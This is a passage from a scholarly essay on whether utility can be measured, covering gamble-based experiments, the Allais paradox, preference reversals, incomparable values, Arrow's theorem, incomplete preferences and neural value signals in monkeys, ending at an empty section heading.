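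This matters if we want utility to measure how strongly she prefers one thing to another, or how much good it does her. Suppose she judges, on reflection, that going from nothing to £40 is as big an improvement as going from £40 to £100. Then £40 is at 0.5 on a scale of improvements, but at 0.6 on the scale derived from her gambles.

There is a reasonable case for trusting the gambles. When she turns down the £40, she risks losing the step from nothing to £40 in order to gain the step from £40 to £100. She is only just willing to do this at a 60 per cent chance of winning, or odds of three to two, so she is treating the step she might lose as one and a half times as important as the step she might gain. It is hard to say what else "how much it matters to her" would mean, or why we should believe her verbal judgement over a decision with money at stake. But someone could be cautious about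 her own good, and turn down a gamble that would be better for her on average because she can't bear the thought of ending up with nothing. The axioms allow this, because they require her to maximise the average of some function of the outcomes, and that function might not be linear in how good the outcomes are for her.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised this objection against the economist John Harsanyi, who had used the theorem to argue for utilitarianism. On their view, Harsanyi had at most shown that overall good is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being, which might be a different quantity. Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the objection assumes "well-being" already had an exact quantitative meaning. She tentatively concludes that before the 1940s it didn't. Utilitarians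 could rank lives as better or worse, but their use of the word didn't determine which of several ways of assigning numbers to that ranking was right. On this view, Harsanyi was making a vague word precise rather than confusing two quantities, and he then asked whether utilitarianism was true on that reading.

If Greaves is right, Harsanyi isn't changing the subject when he measures utility with gambles, but nobody has to adopt his scale. Using Bentham's faintest noticeable pleasure as the unit would also give "utility" a precise meaning, and someone who prefers that unit isn't making a mistake about gambles.

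### A dice game at Harvard

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, were the first to publish measurements of this kind from real decisions. From February to May 1949, they ran gambling sessions with ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, who each got a dollar to play with at the start of a session. The experimenters showed a card with a poker dice hand, such as 66431 (a pair of sixes), and a sum of money. A player who accepted the bet rolled five dice. He won the sum if he beat the hand and lost five cents if he didn't. If he refused the bet, no money changed hands. Players knew the odds and had a reference card showing whether each offer was better or worse than fair.

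Mosteller and Nogee assigned a utility of 0 to refusing a bet and −1 to losing five cents. If a player is indifferent about a bet that he wins with probability *p*, its expected utility must be 0, so the utility of the prize is (1 − *p*)/*p*. For a hand that he would beat one time in six, this comes to 5. The experimenters varied the prize until he was indifferent. A player who cared only about average winnings would be indifferent at 25 cents. If he was indifferent at 30 cents instead, then 30 cents had a utility of 5 for him. Seven hands, with chances of winning from two in three down to about one in a hundred, gave seven points on each player's utility curve.

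Players could only accept or refuse an offer, and they didn't always give the same answer to the same offer, so it wasn't obvious how to tell when they were indifferent. Mosteller and Nogee borrowed a solution from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. He had asked people to compare pairs of stimuli, such as lights, many times, and ranked one light as brighter if they picked it more than half the time. In the dice game, Mosteller and Nogee counted a player as indifferent to an offer if he accepted it half the time.

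This produced curves for all but one of the players, a student whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to be risk-averse and the guardsmen tended to seek risk. According to The Harvard Crimson's *'Roll' em!' Cry Soc. Rel. Guinea Pigs*, Mosteller thought a dollar meant more to the guardsmen. The curves can't show that, because the unit of each man's curve is his own loss of five cents, and the experiment doesn't compare one man's loss with another's.

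After weeks of measurement, the experimenters used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets. A player now saw two hands, with one prize for beating only the weaker hand and another for beating both. They predicted that he would accept the bet if its expected utility on his curve was positive. Mosteller and Nogee found that their predictions were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct", as Moscati reports. They also made some predictions about choices between two gambles, which were only slightly better than assuming that each man would choose the higher average winnings, according to Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*.

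Davidson and his co-authors had three complaints about the design. First, Mosteller and Nogee never systematically checked whether they had an interval scale. If four prizes have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a coin toss between the best and the worst should be as good as a coin toss between the middle two, since both average 1.5. Unless someone tests implications like this one, the spacing of the numbers is only an assumption. Second, almost every decision was between gambling and not gambling, so a man who enjoyed rolling dice would seem to value the prizes more than he did. Third, Mosteller and Nogee assumed in their calculations that players treated a one-in-six chance as exactly one in six.

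Their own experiment, with nineteen Stanford students in 1954, avoided most of these problems. Each student usually chose between two gambles that depended on an event he treated as equally likely to happen or not. The two outcomes of each gamble therefore had equal weight, whatever he thought about other probabilities. The researchers scored losing 4 cents as −1 and winning 6 cents as +1, looked for sums of money with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5, and tested whether further choices were consistent with these numbers.

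For 15 of the 19 students, every prediction held within the accuracy of the method, leaving aside predictions about sure sums. One student chose between a gamble that would lose him 4 cents or win him a larger sum and another that would win him 6 or 11 cents. The first gamble has the higher average only if the larger sum is more than 21 cents. His earlier choices implied that he would prefer it even at 18 cents, and he did. When Davidson and colleagues measured eight students again, seven gave substantially the same results. Regnault wanted this kind of agreement from his thermometers, although here it holds only for even chances of winning or losing small sums.

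### Allais's choices

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais led the opposition to expected utility. He had devised a pair of choices that remains a problem for the theory. The first is between 100 million francs for sure and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. Many people choose the sure 100 million in the first and the 10 per cent chance of 500 million in the second.

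No utility function is consistent with both choices. If the utility of 500 million is 1, the utility of receiving nothing is 0, and the utility of 100 million is *u*, then preferring the sure sum requires *u* > 0.10 + 0.89*u*, so *u* must be above 10/11. Preferring the 10 per cent chance of 500 million requires 0.10 > 0.11*u*, so *u* must be below 10/11.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a similar pattern with smaller, hypothetical prizes in 1979. When they asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, 80 per cent took the sure sum. When they divided both chances by four, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. If 4,000 has a utility of 1, the majority in the first choice values 3,000 at more than 0.8, and the majority in the second values it at less than 0.8. Random mistakes probably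 don't explain this reversal, because they would normally shrink a large majority towards an even split, not turn it into a majority for the other option.

One response is to keep utility but drop the assumption that people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, each probability has a decision weight, and people give small chances too much weight and large ones too little. With the weights they estimated in 1992, a 60 per cent chance counts for about 0.47. The woman who was indifferent between £40 and a 60 per cent chance of £100 would then have a utility for £40 of about 0.47 instead of 0.6, and most of her apparent risk aversion would come from how she treats probabilities. The same answer gives a different utility because the measurement depends on a theory of how she chooses, much as a thermometer reading depends on a theory of how mercury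 expands.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In each of Allais's choices, a person picks one of two options. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bets and choices in gambling decisions*, compared this method with pricing. They used pairs of bets with about the same average winnings. One bet in each pair, the "P bet", offered a high chance of a small prize, such as a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other, the "$ bet", offered a lower chance of a larger prize, such as a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. People chose between the bets in each pair, and later put a price on each bet separately.

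If a single utility function determines both a person's choices and her prices, she should put the higher price on the bet she chooses. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants (73 per cent) put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair in which they had chosen the P bet. Only 29 ever made the opposite reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize influences it less.

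In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that this result had no relevance to economics. They listed possible explanations, including weak incentives and confusion about the task, and designed experiments to control for them, but the reversals persisted. People who had chosen the P bet priced the $ bet higher 56 per cent of the time when the bets were hypothetical, and 70 per cent of the time (69 of 99 choices) when they could win real money. With real money, people who had chosen the $ bet priced the P bet higher only 13 per cent of the time (22 of 174 choices).

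Other economists objected that the reversals might come from the payment scheme. Grether and Plott encouraged honest prices by drawing a random offer for the bet. If the offer was at least as high as the seller's price, she got the offer, and otherwise she played the bet. Naming her true price is her best strategy if she satisfies the independence axiom, but perhaps not if she has preferences like those in Allais's example. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used a scheme without this problem and still found reversals. They also had people choose between each bet and a sure sum that lay between the prices they had given for the two bets. About two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the $ bet alone. In these cases, people had priced the $ bet above the sure sum but chose the sum over the bet. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved circular preferences.

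### Mistakes or constructed preferences

One view is that people have a true utility function and make mistakes when they report it. Another is that people often construct their preferences when asked, as Payne, Bettman and Johnson argued, and that they answer differently when asked for a price than when asked to choose.

Random mistakes do not easily explain the reversals. If people made mistakes equally often when choosing and when pricing, the two kinds of reversal would be about equally common, but Grether and Plott counted 69 of one and 22 of the other. Unequal error rates could produce those counts. Leaving out ties, the counts fit if 88 per cent of people really preferred the $ bet, 8 per cent of price comparisons were wrong and 32 per cent of choices were wrong. But people who made random errors in 32 per cent of their choices would contradict themselves more than 40 per cent of the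 time when they faced the same pair twice. In experiments that repeat choices between gambles, people typically switch about a quarter of the time, though more often when the options are close. Those error rates would also make choices much less reliable than prices, whereas Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most reversals to the prices.

A defender of true utilities can reply that the mistakes are systematic. Perhaps people know what the $ bet is worth to them, but the large prize distorts the price they name. To distinguish this from the view that people construct a value when asked, we can give them a chance to correct themselves. If there is a true value to find, different methods and starting points should lead them towards the same answer.

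Some evidence suggests that they correct themselves. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu turned people who reversed their preferences into money pumps. They sold a participant the $ bet at her high price, let her swap it for the P bet she preferred, bought that back at her low price and started again. After a few rounds of losing money, people stopped reversing. Savage corrected himself without losing money. He made the usual pair of choices when Allais presented the two decisions to him, but after restating them as lotteries with numbered tickets, he concluded that his second choice had been a mistake.

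Not everyone who hears Savage's argument accepts it. When Slovic and Tversky gave students written arguments from both sides in 1974, most of those who had chosen as Allais predicted stuck to their choices. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for the axioms in 2022. They asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to follow, then showed them where their choices had broken one. Many revised their choices to fit the axioms.

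However, people can become consistent without discovering a value they already had. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people an unpleasant noise and asked whether they would listen to it again for a certain sum, 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. Participants then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but the 50-cent group wanted about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40. Each person's answers could pass a test of consistency even though an arbitrary number had set their level. The size of this effect is in doubt, because Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller gap, which could have been due to chance.

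## Values with no common unit

As the second premise of the sceptical argument suggests, people's answers may shift with the question because they value several things and have no fixed rate for exchanging one for another. Whether this rules out a utility function depends on what is missing. People may be able to rank two jobs even if they can't say how much better one is than the other. If they can't rank them, they may only need more information.

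### Missing units, missing rankings and missing facts

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang separates several ideas that often share one name. Two things are incommensurable if no unit measures the value of both. They are incomparable if neither is better than the other, they aren't equally good, and no other positive comparative relation holds between them.

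Suppose you could spend your annual bonus on a car or give it to Oxfam. There may be no unit that measures the value of both, but giving the money away could still be morally better. Options can therefore be comparable even when they are incommensurable, meaning that their values have no common unit. Incomparable options must also be incommensurable, because a shared unit would be enough to compare them. Incomparability is the more serious problem, because a utility function needs a complete ranking.

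Chang holds that every comparison is made in some respect. Chalk and cheese seem impossible to compare until someone specifies a respect such as taste, in which cheese is better. Sometimes the respect doesn't apply to one of the things. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than a pear, because numbers can't have a taste. Chang calls this noncomparability and thinks it never arises in a real choice.

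Two options can seem incomparable to someone who doesn't know enough about them. In Chang's 1997 *Introduction* to a book on incomparability, someone is choosing between a Hitchcock thriller and a concert of Bach played on wine glasses. She wants whichever she will enjoy more, but has no idea how much she will like the wine glasses. There may well be a fact about which evening she would prefer, and hearing a recording might reveal it. Without that information, she might choose by novelty instead, which makes the choice easier by changing the basis for comparison.

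### The small-improvement argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the main argument that some options are incomparable, rather than equally good or hard to judge. It uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist.

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
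2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. So the original legal career is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as the musical one.

The last step works because a small change to one of two equal things makes them unequal. If two bags of flour weigh exactly the same, adding a gram to one makes it heavier. In the same way, if the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would make it the better career.

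Decision theorists discussed a version of the argument about preferences before philosophers applied it to value. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. The argument can be turned into an experiment. When someone says she has no preference between two jobs, the experimenter adds £200 to the salary of one. If she was indifferent, she should now prefer that job. If she still can't choose, she probably wasn't indifferent, though she might just be unsure what she wants. She differs from the coffee drinker who couldn't taste one extra grain of sugar, because she knows that £200 is an improvement.

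John Broome replies that the boundary between better and worse is merely vague. If all the possible legal careers are lined up from worst paid to best paid, those at one end are worse than the musical career and those at the other are better. Between them is a zone where neither the legal nor the musical career seems better. On Raz's view, it can be false that a legal career in this zone is better than the musical one, and also false that it is worse. On Broome's view, each of these claims is neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

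Broome's argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle. If it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. Suppose there is a zone where it is false that either career is better than the other. Its upper edge is surely blurred, so for some well-paid legal career, it is neither true nor false that it is better than the musical one. It is definitely false that the musical career is better than this legal career. By the collapsing principle, the legal career is better, which contradicts the assumption that this is neither true nor false. Broome concludes that the whole zone must be vague.

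He defends the principle by pointing out that an object is heavier if the scales tip towards it even slightly. Chang objects that this is plausible only for things that have a unit, like weight, and it is hard to believe every value has one. Other philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle. Defenders of vagueness now rely more on a simpler argument: everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague, so if vagueness explains Raz's example, we don't need incomparability as well.

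Chang has a third interpretation, on which the careers are comparable but "on a par". She compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is clearly worse than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference in one dimension can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Critics have questioned this chain of steps, which resembles the argument that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never destroys a heap.

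If both legal careers are on a par with the musical one, we can still compare them, but no utility function can represent the comparison. Neither legal career can get a higher or lower number than the musical one, so all three must get the same number. But the better-paid legal career has to get a higher number than the other. If the comparison is vague, there is also no single correct set of numbers. Such a set could exist only if we have trouble comparing the careers because we don't know enough about them.

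### The case against a universal scale

Philosophers mostly argue about which options really are better, but in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) make the psychological claim that people have no universal scale of value they could use for all their choices. They discuss ordinary choices between cameras, flats and jobs, and leave aside gambles and grand questions like the price of human dignity. Their definition of incommensurability is stronger than Chang's because it requires that values lack both a common unit and any higher standard for comparing them.

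In Walasek and Brown's main example, a university is hiring an assistant professor. One candidate has an h-index of 62, meaning that 62 of her papers have at least 62 citations each, and students rate her teaching at 4.0 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7.0. A "covering value" is Walasek and Brown's term for a standard that lets people compare options in a particular context. If the covering value is research, the panel should hire the first candidate, and if it is teaching, the second. But if the university tells the panel to consider both, Walasek and Brown say there is no further value of "academic quality" that could determine whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

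People can trade one thing off against another when both contribute to the same covering value. Suppose that a rise of one standard deviation in extraversion improves teaching by 0.7 standard deviations, while the same rise in conscientiousness improves it by 0.4. Then, for teaching, one standard deviation of extraversion is worth 1.75 standard deviations of conscientiousness. For research, conscientiousness might matter more. Most models of choice give each attribute a single weight, which can't be right for both purposes.

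Walasek and Brown distinguish four types of choice by how many covering values are involved. In the first, there is none, and people can only choose at random. This is rare, since even chalk and cheese can be compared as paperweights. In the second, which is also rare, there is only one. In the third, which is common, there are several, but only one matters at the time. For example, someone might reasonably pick a sorbet over a bag of fries when she is thirsty, and the fries over the sorbet later, when she is hungry. In the fourth, two or more covering values matter at once, as in the hiring panel's problem.

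In this last type, Walasek and Brown expect people to fall back on ranks or a single criterion. If the panel can't weigh the first candidate's lead in research against anything in teaching, it needs to know only who is ahead on each criterion, not by how much. It can then let one criterion decide, or count how many criteria each candidate wins. Walasek and Brown connect this with evidence that people judge single quantities by rank too. In a model called decision by sampling, someone who thinks of two incomes below her own and six above it values her income at 0.25, because it is higher than two of the eight.

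A panel that lets one criterion decide still has to pick the criterion. Walasek and Brown accept that no higher value can settle this, but they don't have a general theory of what does. This is a weakness, because if we can explain any reversal by saying that the covering value changed, the explanation is as empty as the trivial utility function. To avoid this, we need evidence of the covering value other than the choice itself. Walasek and Brown suggest analysing the reasons people give in their own words.

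### Does choosing require a single scale?

A common reply is that people manage to choose, so they must have a way to compare their options. Phil Price argued on a statistics blog that anyone looking for the best phone has to combine speed, cost and battery life into one measure of preference. One reader pointed out that a buyer can prefer phone A to B, C and D just by preferring it to each of them, even if she also prefers B to C, C to D and D to B. Price himself considered a phone that is better than the others in every way, which a buyer could pick without weighing one feature against another. He asked whether, if that phone then became more expensive, she would suddenly acquire a measure of preference or find one she already had.

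Jonathan Baron has a better argument, in which a pregnant woman has a dangerous brain infection and the treatment would increase her chance of a miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, and Baron concludes that she can weigh the two risks on one scale. Walasek and Brown answer that she may be following a rule that involves no weighing, such as putting the more serious danger first.

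We could test this by varying the risks. If she always puts her own survival first, she should accept the treatment however likely it is to cause a miscarriage. If she refuses above some fixed level of risk, she may be using a threshold. But if the risk of miscarriage she would accept rises steadily with the danger of the infection, she is trading the two risks off, and we can estimate the rate. Similarly, if the hiring panel would be equally happy with either candidate, it is treating a point of teaching as worth about 7.3 points of h-index. We can then check whether it uses a similar rate for the next pair of candidates. This check doesn't require "academic quality" to exist in any deeper sense.

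### The price of pain

Walasek and Brown's evidence is mostly that exchange rates aren't stable. In *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009) tested this with an auction for pain relief. In each round, participants felt one electric shock and then decided how much of that round's cash to offer to avoid fifteen more. They offered more to avoid a given shock when it was worse than other recent shocks. Their offers also depended heavily on how much cash they had in that round, but not on their overall wealth. Both results seem incompatible with a stable exchange rate between pain and money.

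A single utility scale can account for the effect of cash. Suppose a participant's utility is the logarithm of the money she has left in the round, minus a fixed amount *D* if she suffers the shocks. If she has *m* pence and pays *p* to avoid them, her utility is log(*m* − *p*). If she keeps the money and suffers, it is log *m* − *D*. These are equal when *p* = *m*(1 − e^(−*D*)), which is the most she will pay. This is a fixed fraction of her cash, so doubling her cash doubles her offer, even though the pain is just as bad. She has to treat each round's cash as if it were all the money she had, which is strange but doesn't mean that she lacks a common scale for money and pain.

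The effect of recent shocks has two possible explanations. Her offers may depend on how a shock ranks among recent ones, as Walasek and Brown would expect. Or the same shock may hurt more after several mild ones, so that she is paying more to avoid worse pain. In *Does the brain calculate value?*, Vlaev, Chater and colleagues (2011) review research on comparison and note that sugar solutions likewise seem sweeter when most of the others in a test are weak. The second explanation needs a fixed rule for how past shocks affect pain, because we could explain any pattern of offers if we were free to invent a new utility function for every sequence of shocks.

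An experiment in the same review is harder to reconcile with the idea that people have fixed values. People valued a 50 per cent chance of winning £200 by picking a sum from a list. When the list was £40, £50, £60 and £70, the most popular answer was £60. When it was £90, £100, £110 and £120, the most popular was £100. Someone who values the gamble at £100 should pick £70 from the first list, and someone who values it at £60 should pick £90 from the second. Even a mixture of people with different fixed values couldn't produce both results, unless the lists happened to go to very different groups.

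### What a third option can do

Experiments on context effects usually offer some people two options and others the same two plus a third. For example, three flats might be scored out of 4 for location and for cheapness. The central flat scores 4 and 0, the suburban flat 0 and 4, and the midway flat 2 and 2.

Researchers have found three main effects of adding an option. In the attraction effect, adding a flat that is as expensive as the central one but slightly further out, with scores of 3 and 0, makes the central flat more popular. In the compromise effect, adding the suburban flat moves people who were evenly split between the central and midway flats towards the midway one. In the similarity effect, adding a near copy of the central flat takes more people from the central flat than from the suburban one.

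Walasek and Brown suggest that the third option changes which covering value people have in mind. They argue that a common currency would fix the trade-off between location and price, so it is hard to see why a third flat would change it. They imagine telling people who are choosing a phone to care most about battery life, and predict that the context effects would disappear. They are probably right, but someone who believes in a single utility scale would predict the same, because people who care only about battery life will pick the phone whose battery lasts longest.

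The similarity effect doesn't require anyone's preferences to change. Suppose 50 people like a central flat best and 50 prefer a suburban one. If an equally good copy of the central flat appears, the 50 who prefer the central flat will divide between the two versions, and the suburban flat will keep its 50. The attraction effect is harder to explain, because if everyone has a fixed ranking of flats, a new flat can take people away from the central flat but can't bring it any new ones.

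However, the effect doesn't require incommensurable values. In a model by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson, which Vlaev and colleagues discuss, people compare each option's advantages and disadvantages with those of the others, and disadvantages count for more. In a simplified version, people add up points for every comparison, and disadvantages count double. The central flat beats the suburban one by 4 points on location and loses by 4 on cheapness, so it scores 4 − 8 = −4. The suburban flat also scores −4, so they tie. When the inferior central flat is added, the good central flat beats it by 1 point and has no disadvantage, which raises the good flat's total to −3. The suburban flat beats the inferior one by 4 points on cheapness but loses by 3 on location, which adds 4 − 6 = −2 and lowers its total to −6, so people choose the good central flat.

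The same arithmetic produces the compromise effect. The central and midway flats tie at −2 when they are the only options. Adding the suburban flat lowers the central flat to −6 but the midway flat only to −4, because the midway flat's disadvantages are smaller. The rule gets the similarity effect wrong, but differences in taste can explain that effect.

In these calculations, a point of location is always worth exactly as much as a point of cheapness, but a flat's total score depends on which other flats are available. The attraction and compromise effects are therefore evidence against a fixed number for each flat, but not against a common unit for location and cheapness. People may also learn from the list of options. Someone who knows little about cameras might choose the middle one because she guesses that it suits the average buyer, without any change in what she wants from a camera.

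More direct evidence comes from experiments by Stéphane Deparis and colleagues. Participants chose between flats that differed in rent and distance from the city centre, and some could also answer that they were indifferent or that they "cannot compare" the two. Those who had the second option chose it almost 20 per cent of the time. When it wasn't available, participants tended to say they were indifferent instead. A study without this option would therefore record many pairs as equally good when participants hadn't ranked them. The experiments don't show whether participants would have ranked the flats if they had thought for longer.

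### Arrow's theorem inside one head

If Walasek and Brown are right that people rely on ranks, then a result about voting limits how consistent their preferences can be. Suppose a hiring panel ranks three candidates on three criteria. Teaching ranks them A, B, C, research ranks them B, C, A, and service to the university ranks them C, A, B. A beats B on teaching and service, B beats C on teaching and research, and C beats A on research and service. If the panel prefers whichever candidate wins on most criteria, it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so no utility function fits its preferences.

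Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the problem extends beyond majority rule. When a finite number of voters each rank at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one complete and transitive ranking while also meeting three further conditions. If every voter prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must place it higher. The overall ranking of two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two. No voter may be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

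When Arrow's theorem is applied to criteria instead of voters, a dictator is a criterion that always determines the ranking. That would be unacceptable in politics, but a panel that always hires the best researcher is coherent. The theorem therefore shows that people with several values who rank every option must either always follow one criterion or give up one of Arrow's other conditions, not that they must contradict themselves.

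Adding up ranks, for example, makes the ranking of two options depend on a third. Walasek and Brown illustrate this with three flats ranked on seven criteria, where the lowest total wins. The first flat's ranks add up to 13, the second's to 14 and the third's to 15. When the second flat is withdrawn and the other two are ranked again, the third beats the first on four of the seven criteria. It now wins with a total of 10 to the first flat's 11, although neither flat has changed.

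Such reversals are inevitable only for some ways of combining ranks, although Walasek and Brown call them inevitable. They mention one way to avoid the reversals, which is to use more information than ranks, but this works only if the criteria share some scale. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when each voter has an interval scale, as long as one voter's scale cannot be compared with another's.

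The panel can also stop trying to rank everyone, and prefer one candidate to another only when the first is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule never produces a cycle, its comparison of two candidates never depends on a third, and it has no dictator, but it leaves A, B and C unranked.

### Several utility functions at once

Preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked may still be represented by a set of utility functions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved this for gambles in 2004. They dropped completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and kept the others, with a slightly different form of continuity. For anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a set of utility functions such that the person ranks one gamble at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function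 in the set.

Suppose it takes two utility functions to represent the nurse's preferences, one giving more weight to free time and the other to pay. The clinic has also offered her a slightly better-paid version of its job.

| Job | Time-weighted function | Pay-weighted function |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 6 | 5 |
| Clinic, better paid | 7 | 6 |
| Hospital | 4 | 8 |
| School | 4.5 | 6 |

The better-paid clinic job scores higher than the original on both functions, so she prefers it. The functions order the clinic and the hospital differently, with or without the better pay, so she doesn't rank either clinic job against the hospital. This is the pattern in Raz's example. The same numbers could represent vagueness, with each function standing for one way of making "better" precise.

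The two columns need no common unit. We could multiply every number in one column by 100 without changing any of her preferences, because we never add a number from one column to one from the other.

The nurse's two functions make some definite predictions, although Walasek and Brown write that models with incomplete preferences typically assume little can be said about choice without a common scale. She doesn't rank the school against the clinic or the hospital. But a coin toss between the clinic and the hospital has an expected utility of 5 on the first function and 6.5 on the second. The school scores 4.5 and 6, so she should prefer the coin toss. If she reliably refused it, these two functions would be wrong.

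When options are unranked, we also need a rule for what a person may choose. Sen's rule, which he calls maximisation, allows any option that isn't worse than another available one. Isaac Levi's rule is stricter and requires the option to be best on at least one relevant consideration. Suppose the university has a third candidate with an h-index of 50 and a teaching rating of 5. Neither of the others is better at both research and teaching, so Sen's rule allows the panel to hire her. Levi's rule doesn't, if those are the only considerations, because she is the best at neither.

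### Money pumps and memory

Critics argue that someone with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Suppose the nurse has the better-paid clinic job. A recruiter offers her the hospital job, and since she doesn't rank the two, she may accept. He then offers her the clinic job at its original, lower pay. She doesn't rank that against the hospital job either, so she may accept again and end up with a job she considers worse than the one she started with.

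This money pump is weaker than the stamp collector's because the nurse has no preference for making either swap and could just as well refuse. Her preferences allow her to make herself worse off, but the argument doesn't show that they will lead her to do so.

Philosophers have offered several replies. Broome thinks there is nothing puzzling about someone who repudiates her earlier choice. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that a career takes commitment, so the reasons for pursuing one are also reasons not to keep switching. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can create a new reason to stick with one by committing herself to it. Anders Herlitz objects that theories with a second step like Chang's can still allow money pumps. These theories violate the principle that an option someone may choose from a set should remain acceptable when other options are removed. He adds that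 further conditions on the second step might solve the problem.

A simpler solution is for the nurse never to accept a job she considers worse than her current job or any job she has already left. When the recruiter offers her the original clinic job, she remembers leaving a better-paid version of it and refuses. She can always follow this rule by staying where she is, and no series of swaps can lead her to a job worse than one she had before.

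The rule makes her choices depend on her past. A nurse who started at the hospital may accept the original clinic job, while one who came from the better-paid clinic job may not, even if they have the same preferences and face the same two jobs. Some people think that only the future should matter to a rational choice. But the money-pump argument is itself a criticism of where the nurse's whole series of choices leads, and if that criticism is fair, she can hardly be wrong to take the series into account. The rule relies on her memory, so the recruiter can still exploit her if she forgets the job she left.

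It also makes her preferences harder to infer. An observer sees her leave the better-paid clinic job for the hospital and then refuse the original clinic job. These choices fit someone with complete preferences who ranks the hospital first. If she had turned down the hospital at the start, she would have looked like someone who ranks the better-paid clinic job first. The observer would have to see her choose from several starting points, or ask her, to discover that she ranks neither above the other.

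## Whether the brain computes a single value

When the nurse's choices leave her ranking unclear, evidence from her brain might help. If her brain contained a signal that rose with the value of every kind of option, and she chose the option with the strongest signal, her utility would be a physical quantity, like blood pressure, as well as a summary of her behaviour. Without such a signal, a utility function might still fit her choices. In 1953 Milton Friedman compared economic agents to an expert billiards player, who makes his shots as if he had worked out the geometry, though he hasn't.

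Economists have usually claimed only that people choose as if they were maximizing utility. Neuroeconomists, who study how brains make choices, have mostly gone further and assumed that the brain has a common currency, a single scale of value on which it compares all options. To confirm this, they would need to find a signal that responds to different goods at the rate at which the animal trades one for another, keeps its scale when the alternatives change, and affects what the animal chooses. Much of the search has focused on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes.

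### Recording from monkeys

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings of single neurons in this region from monkeys choosing between two juices in varying amounts. They first used each monkey's choices to work out its exchange rate between the juices, then looked for cells whose firing followed that rate. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020), which adapts the task for mice, describes the method.

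Call the juice that a monkey prefers in equal amounts A, and the other one B. It takes one drop of A over one drop of B, but switches to B if the amount of B is large enough. If it is indifferent between one drop of A and two drops of B, the relative value of A is 2. Monkeys don't switch at exactly the same point every time, so researchers fit a curve. In later work from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, the chance that a monkey takes *b* drops of B over *a* drops of A is

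Φ(*k* + *s* log(*b*/*a*)),

leaving aside a term for which juice came first. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into one half. The monkey is therefore indifferent when *b*/*a* equals e^(−*k*/*s*), which is the relative value. If *k* is −1.4 and *s* is 2, this comes to about 2, and the monkey takes three drops of B over one of A 79 per cent of the time. The number *s* is the steepness of the curve. If both numbers were twice as large, the relative value would be the same, but the monkey would take the three drops of B 94 per cent of the time.

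Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of cells. Some fired according to the value of one particular juice on offer, whichever juice the monkey then took. Others fired according to which juice it chose. The rest fired according to the value of the chosen juice, so they should respond equally to one drop of A and two drops of B. None of these responses depended on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right.

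The cells for chosen value come closest to encoding a common currency, because their firing matches the rate at which the monkey trades one juice for the other. But they reflect a choice the monkey has already made, and a signal that drives the choice must come before it. The cells for offered juice could provide that signal, though a cell that fires more as the amount of juice B rises might be tracking amount rather than value. In other experiments, responses in the region changed as animals became full, which suggests that at least some cells respond to more than the amount.

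### Stimulating the cells

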